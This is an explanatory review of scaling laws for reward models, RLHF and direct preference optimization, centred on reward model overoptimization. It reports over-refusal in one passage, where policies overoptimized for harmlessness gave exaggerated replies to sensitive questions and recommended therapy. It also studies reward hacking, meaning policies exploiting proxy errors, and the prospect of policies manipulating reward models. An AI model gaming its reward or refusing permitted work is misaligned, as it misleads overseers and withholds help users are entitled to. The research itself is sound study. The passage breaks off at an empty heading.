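# Scaling laws for reward models, preference optimization and reinforcement learning: can small experiments predict large ones?

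## What does it mean to predict a large post-training run from small ones?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power used to build it. Researchers fit the formula to small runs and use it to forecast the results of larger ones before carrying them out. The practice developed in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to apply it to post-training, which is everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

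### What post-training does

A pretrained model continues text, but the continuation may not be useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model before post-training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Lambert groups the methods that produce this change into fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most scaling studies of post-training deal with the last two.

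In both of these, the language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

Most of what people like in an answer has no formula, so developers collect comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one, and the developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, to reproduce those choices. The standard kind rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a single number r and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

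P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model gives an answer a 50% chance of being preferred when both answers score the same, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss on a pair is therefore 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Because the loss depends only on the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, so scores from two separately trained reward models have no common zero.

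Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is

maximise: average r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the KL term, defined properly below, measures how far the policy has moved and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging that price: the reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones in its training data, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few answers with high scores.

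Direct preference methods, such as the well-known DPO, do not use a separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities. These methods then use the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a checking function. For a math problem, the function checks whether the answer matches the known solution.

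### The pretraining precedent

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, roughly the model's average surprise at the next token of unseen text. When data and training time were ample, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether from one million to two million or from half a billion to a billion. On logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, which the forecaster extends to larger models. Halving the loss at this rate would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar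 laws for data (exponent 0.095) and for optimally allocated compute (0.050).

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never wholly predictable. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, based on their older fit. Under the newer fit, both should grow equally, by a little over threefold each.

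To explain why the two fits disagreed, Hoffmann and colleagues point to the learning rate, the size of each training update, which normally shrinks over the planned length of a run. The earlier study planned every run to the same length and used losses measured partway through. The loss halfway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the true relation curves slightly at larger sizes. Neither problem would have been obvious from how well the line fitted.

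Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model their fits recommended. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. In one of their three fitting methods, the largest runs used about 1/190 of Gopher's compute, so the prediction extrapolated a long way. The result is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its data, but weaker evidence for the exact optimum, since another of the three methods put the best size at 40 billion parameters and one run isn't enough to tell which was right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later disputed that method's estimates and their confidence intervals.

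A scaling curve's fitting range is the span of model sizes, data or compute used to fit it. An extrapolation test compares the curve with measurements from outside that range. A curve that has passed no such test may still be right, but its fit to its own data is weak evidence that it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one regime to another.

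### Why small experiments have to stand in for large ones

Predicting large runs from small ones is less established in post-training than in pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning on language models lacks comparable predictive methods. Without a reliable way to identify promising techniques early, progress depends on large experiments that most academic groups cannot run.

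The published studies are therefore small. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law for dividing compute between pretraining and post-training on models of about 50 million to 680 million parameters. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips across all its experiments, and its largest run outside the fitting range used a 14-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, and that stage alone cost $2.6 million.

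Developers with bigger budgets extrapolate too, often without drawing a curve. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion-parameter scale before it had its final model, and working out a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Such a team mostly wants to know which of two recipes will be better in the final run. This is less demanding than forecasting the final score, because an error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking can reverse at larger scale if the recipes' curves cross. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better at small budgets come out worse when extrapolated to large ones.

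### Four different extrapolations

"Scaling up" can mean at least four things in this literature, and success at one says little about the others.

The least demanding prediction is for a longer run of the same model. The model, data and recipe stay the same, and the forecaster already has the first part of the curve. Kaplan and colleagues could roughly predict the loss of a much longer pretraining run this way. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a reinforcement learning run and compared it with the next 50,000. The forecaster has to assume that the curve keeps its shape and that the run stays stable.

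Predicting the effect of more data also requires assuming that the new examples resemble the old ones, which is often untrue of preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept collecting comparisons as their models improved. Their final reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on pairs from the earliest models, 70% on pairs from a middle batch and 67% on pairs from the most heavily trained ones. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so the later comparisons were a harder kind of data. Whether a trend appears also depends on the test set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs and saw power laws on tests with planted flaws, but no trend on tests of subjective taste.

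Post-training starts from a different point when the model is larger. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on standard language tasks without worked examples in the prompt, but raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion models. Extrapolating from the small models alone would have wrongly predicted a drop for the large ones, and for this reason Bai and colleagues warn against naive extrapolation.

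The hardest case is predicting the effect of stronger optimization against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, which is whatever score represents what people really want. As optimization continues, the policy shifts towards the answers that the reward model rates highest, including those it rates highly by mistake. Past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Someone who has measured the gold reward only while it was rising has to predict the fall from data that may show little sign of it.

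Model size is arguably the harder case, because the results of Bai and colleagues also changed direction with size. But they could see the change by running the same benchmark at every size. Under strong optimization, the proxy reward is easy to measure but misleading, and measuring the gold reward usually means paying people for more comparisons.

These categories overlap in practice. A longer reinforcement learning run against a learned reward model also optimizes more strongly against that model, so extrapolating to a longer run, otherwise the easiest case, becomes the hardest. A verifiable reward weakens that link, provided the policy cannot pass the check without solving the problem. Large production runs also often change the model, the data and the length of training together.

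### How far has the policy moved?

Studying optimization strength requires a horizontal axis, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over answers y from the trained policy π

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and natural logarithms give the KL divergence in nats. Suppose that after training, the policy produces only the best 5% of its old answers, in the same relative proportions. Each of those answers is now 20 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

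Plots often use d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain that this is natural because, for a small change to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, while reward normally grows in proportion to it. Reward should then rise linearly with d, and in their runs it roughly did for much of training.

The simplest way to apply optimization involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence from a formula that was already in use:

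KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and drawing a single sample can be derived by ranking answers by reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single sample is uniformly distributed on this scale, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers gives log n from the first factor and −(n − 1)/n from the second, which add up to about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

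Gao and colleagues formed their best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. That is sixty times as many samples, but d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, increases only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%.

The formula is also only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when selection always picks the better answer. The approximation is close when every individual answer is so improbable that n samples hardly ever contain a repeat. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition, but one-word answers won't.

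Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because they found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same amount of optimization. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching even 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A best-of-n result at 6 nats therefore doesn't predict the result of a reinforcement learning run at 6 nats, even with the same starting policy and reward model.

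## How does overoptimization depend on the size of the reward model?

A policy can be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold reward starts to fall, and the improvement with size is smooth enough to fit with a formula. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022, and studies from 2026 still build on their curves.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring an overoptimization curve with human judges would require them to compare new answers at many levels of optimization for every reward model. The differences are often so small that each point on the curve takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and defined its score as the gold reward.

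The researchers used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n sampling and once by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

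One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scores highest is "A sponge", which gets 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among 100 samples, the top answer is about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score is higher, at 0.90, but its gold score is only −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer is a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gives this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so its scores for riddles aren't very reliable either. Results for single prompts are noisy, and a smooth curve appears only after averaging over many of them.

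### The two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold reward R rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence, increased. Gao and colleagues settled on one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The fitted constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains.

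The peak is where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β). Substituting this into the formula gives a maximum gold score of R* = α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1) and the maximum score is R* = βd*. With further optimization, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it more slowly, at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

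The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to forecast. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.40, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If β is 0.35 instead, it peaks at 2.24 when d = 6.4, or about 41 nats. Reducing β by an eighth therefore roughly doubles the KL divergence at the peak. The same change would increase the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak by only 31%.

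This matters less to someone who only needs to know when to stop training. Suppose the forecast for β is 0.35 and the true value is 0.40. Training to 41 nats then earns a gold reward of 1.65, only 8% below the best available, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. The forecast of the score is much worse, since the developer expected 2.24.

### What changes with size

As the proxy grows, β falls for both methods, and Gao and colleagues describe the trend as approximately logarithmic in the number of parameters. α also changes smoothly with size for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning one value of α fits every proxy, so only β depends on size. Because β is lower for a larger proxy, a policy optimized against it can move further from its starting point before the gold reward peaks, and the peak is higher.

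Extending these trends to proxies larger than 3 billion parameters would be risky, and the study reports no test on a held-out larger proxy. Any error in the extrapolated β enters the exponential. If β keeps falling logarithmically, it also reaches zero at some finite size, where the formulas have no peak and the gold reward rises forever. Either overoptimization disappears at that size, which would be remarkable, or the trend stops being logarithmic before then.

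The size of the policy seemed to have little effect on overoptimization, though a stronger policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. They saw a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

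They also varied the amount of preference data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

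None of these runs used a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. A policy trained with a strong penalty stopped earlier on the same gold curve, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### How well did the curves predict?

The best test of the formula is the extension of best-of-n to 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula before collecting any data in that range, and they judged its predictions accurate. The extension added only a short distance in d, but the formula could have failed this test, unlike one chosen after the data were collected.

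The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the later part, but they had already used extrapolation to choose among candidate formulas. The chosen formula therefore extrapolates well partly because it was selected for doing so. Another candidate, which replaced log d with log(1 + d), behaves better near the starting policy, but they rejected it partly because it extrapolated substantially worse.

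That formula also has a known defect near d = 0, where −log d grows without limit and makes the curve's slope infinite. That can't be right for a policy that has barely changed. Gao and colleagues tried a power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), which avoids this problem but needs a third constant. The best fits had small values of γ, for which the power law is nearly the same as the logarithmic form. The best-of-n formula is the case γ = 1, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning arguably differ in how sharply the penalty increases with distance.

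Two further problems limit forecasting from the curves. The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they performed near chance and did not fit the trend. The smooth scaling therefore has a minimum model size, and a small enough experiment would fall below it. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score a developer can always measure. It looks close to a straight line in d, but a linear fit extrapolated poorly.

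### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues first reported the nearly linear relationship between reward and √KL. Their explanation assumes that small changes in the policy produce proportional changes in reward. They expect this because the starting policy has not yet been optimized for the reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, where small changes would have no first-order effect.

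A different derivation gives the same relation for best-of-n. If an answer's reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n samples scores about σ√(2 log n) above the average for large n, and the KL divergence is about log n. The gain in reward is therefore about σ√(2 KL).

No method can do better than this under the same assumption. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from an inequality that limits the average gain of any policy with KL divergence K:

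gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, for every t > 0

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At 10 nats this bound is about 4.5 standard deviations, and the best of 60,000 normal draws, which corresponds to 10 nats, averages about 4.3. Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that their straight line might be an upper bound on reward, and a bound of that shape exists for normally distributed rewards.

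They also saw that it might help predict a large policy's score. In their plots, the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the reward model was the same. If that holds generally, a developer could measure the slope by training a small policy, measure the large policy's score before training, and use the two to estimate its score after training. However, this would estimate only the reward model's score, so it would not predict a fall in the gold reward.

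### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β through two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The first, regressional Goodhart, needs only random error. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average gold score is then

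x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises by three quarters of any gain in the proxy score. The researchers therefore interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers so unlike the reward model's training data that the data no longer guide its scores. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, and think β falls with size because larger reward models are more robust. They also warn that the curves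 may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively, which they did not think their models could do.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same constant. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n against it can do no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four shapes the true reward can take: a steady gain, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. The formula d(α − βd) can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β. Both were positive for these reward models, but a new kind of reward would need its own measurements.

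### What if the errors have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a more basic objection to measuring optimization by KL divergence. The paper models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility.

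The policy does this by giving a vastly overrated answer very rarely. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 points. A policy that raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand gains about a point of average reward, and its KL divergence increases by only roughly 0.001 × log(1,000), or 0.007 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an error of 1,000 would be so improbable that raising its frequency to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

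If errors were heavy-tailed, then, neither the square-root law nor a KL penalty would protect much against overoptimization. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This is the regressional case again, in which selection on noise wastes some effort without lowering utility.

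Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models, one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best find 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average reward. Current reward models therefore seem to have the light tails that the theorem's reassuring case requires. But that case also requires errors to be independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't. The fall that Gao's team measured also suggests that they aren't.

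### Can ensembles change the curve?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that combining several reward models can delay the peak more cheaply than adding parameters or data. Coste and colleagues first reproduced the earlier trends qualitatively, without new estimates of α and β, using openly available models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To make overoptimization easy to see in best-of-n, they had to flip 25% of the preference labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

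They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no overoptimization. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single proxy, but the simple average still overoptimized because one proxy that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up.

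Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance, as one would expect if a penalty only stops the policy early. Ensembles added to the gains from larger proxies, and they still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

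Coste and colleagues also plotted the five 44-million-parameter proxies separately. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. This counts against the conjecture that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, for which Gao's team had found weak support. A curve for "a 44-million-parameter reward model" is therefore an average over seeds, and a developer who trains only one model may get a quite different curve.

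Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic about ensembles, and their evidence is closer to practice because they trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and turned each model into five reward models. The 25 reward models at a given size were about equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation under one percentage point on Reddit summaries. But on both summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time at every size.

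Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles drawn from different runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste's team's did. Even the ensembles from different runs left some reward hacking, because all their members shared certain errors. Summarizers became too brief when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized for factual accuracy and too wordy when they optimized for quality. The most likely reason these results differ from those of Coste's team is the source of the labels. Coste's team used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, which may be easier for small reward models to imitate than people are. The remaining errors would then be mostly random, and averaging and caution can remove random errors.

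### Does fresh feedback reset the curve?

Developers often repeat the whole process: they collect comparisons on the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With the invented values from before (α = 1, β = 0.40, d = 4.5), four rounds would lift it from 1.79 to about 4.3. Most of the gain comes early, since log k grows by 0.69 from the first round to the second but by only 0.29 from the third to the fourth.

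In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round without disappearing, and for most methods the gains flattened after the third round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

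This looks like the predicted pattern, but the mechanism seems different. The most robust recipe pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so the amount of data grew, and restarted the policy from its original state each time, so distance did not add up across rounds. The recipe closest to the formula's assumption, in which each round continues from the last policy, did worst. Once such a policy had overoptimized, it failed to recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is not an entirely clean test of the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, while the formula assumes short rounds that stop well before the peak. The result does suggest that a developer has to stop each round early to get the predicted gain.

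Comparisons of outputs from improved models also help more than an equal number from early models. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. All of the first policy's comparisons came from early models, while two thirds of the second's came from improved ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

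### Larger gold models and other yardsticks

Newer experiments use much larger gold models. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They mainly studied how the best achievable gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

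In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO). Their proxies write out a verdict instead of giving a score, and the gold judge had 32 billion parameters. When the proxy gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger proxies produced better policies, even beyond the policy's own size of 4 billion parameters. Overoptimization occurred here too. Against one 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned first, the policy's rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 Elo points and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Raychev and colleagues present their fits as descriptions of the data and make no forecasts from them.

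All of these studies use another learned model as the gold reward, so the fall in gold reward could be an artefact of the two models diverging. Mathematics problems provide a check because their answers are either right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

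There is less evidence from human judgements, and none of these studies fits its curves to them. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of their policies did not match the reward models' predictions. They also saw overoptimization earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on, so the policies were overoptimized for harmlessness while they could still become more helpful. A single curve for average reward would not have shown that performance on the two goals peaked at different distances from the starting policy.

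## Do the same curves appear when preferences are optimized directly?

The same curves do appear, at least in small models. DPO and similar methods train no separate reward model, yet answer quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, much as it does in RLHF. Most of the evidence comes from one 2024 study of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### The reward hidden in DPO

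Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

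The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so Z cancels. The loss on a pair is then −log σ(z), where

z = β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

Researchers call β log(π/π₀) the implicit reward. Training on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss amounts to fitting a reward model and finding the best policy for it in a single step.

β sets how much probability has to move for each point of reward. Suppose people prefer the chosen answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. At β = 0.1, the policy matches this preference when the chosen answer has gained 10 nats of log-probability relative to the rejected one. At β = 0.01, it has to gain 100 nats. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further, and researchers describe it as a larger KL budget, although β doesn't impose a hard limit.

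### How IPO and SLiC differ

The two best-known alternatives apply a different loss to the same gap z.

| Gap z | DPO: −log σ(z) | IPO: (z − 1)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 9 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers widens, however large it already is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO to correct this. If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but the data contain only three comparisons, all three will favour A about half the time. The data will then imply that A always wins, and DPO's loss will be lowest when the model gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that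 standard RLHF suffers less from this in practice because a regularized reward model never reaches the infinite rewards that such data imply.

IPO instead sets a fixed target for the gap. If a policy starts with two equally likely answers and one is always preferred, DPO raises the preferred answer's probability to 100%. IPO stops at 62% when its penalty coefficient is 1 and at 99% when the coefficient is 0.1.

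SLiC's loss is zero once the gap reaches the margin, so beyond that point it neither widens nor narrows the gap. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) defined the original loss, which compared the answers' log-probabilities without dividing by π₀ and added a term for imitating example answers. The version in the table uses the same ratios as DPO.

### Where the win rate peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three losses on open research models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs, using seven values of β for each loss and size. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate of the models' summaries against the dataset's summaries on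 256 held-out posts, as judged by GPT-4. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so any single measurement is rough.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Runs with larger budgets typically did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. A quarter of the data is only about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated passes over the data cannot explain the decline.

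Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula from Gao's team to the win rates. The formula is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Its root mean square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the data don't show which of the two shapes is right. The choice matters when extrapolating past the peak, where the best-of-n formula falls faster. Neither formula can hold at very large d, because both eventually predict negative win rates, which are impossible.

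The comparison of errors also shows only how well each formula fits points already measured. The researchers don't predict held-out runs or a larger model, or give a formula for how a and b change with size. Despite the paper's title, the result is closer to a recurring shape than to a law that could forecast a new model. The shape does seem fairly general, because DPO and SLiC produced similar trends on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

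The loss is little help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually means a better model. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size. A developer therefore has to generate answers and judge them at every checkpoint.

The probability of the chosen answers is harder to interpret. It often falls during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate at first improved as this probability fell, and declined only later. They had fine-tuned the starting policy on the preferred summaries, so almost any move away from it would make those summaries less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents, including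 one that overfitted and scored only 0.01 on banking tasks. In that comparison, however, the best guide to a good checkpoint was whether the correct responses had become more probable than they were at the start. The results may differ because a good summary can take many forms, while a tool call has few correct ones.

### What changes with model size

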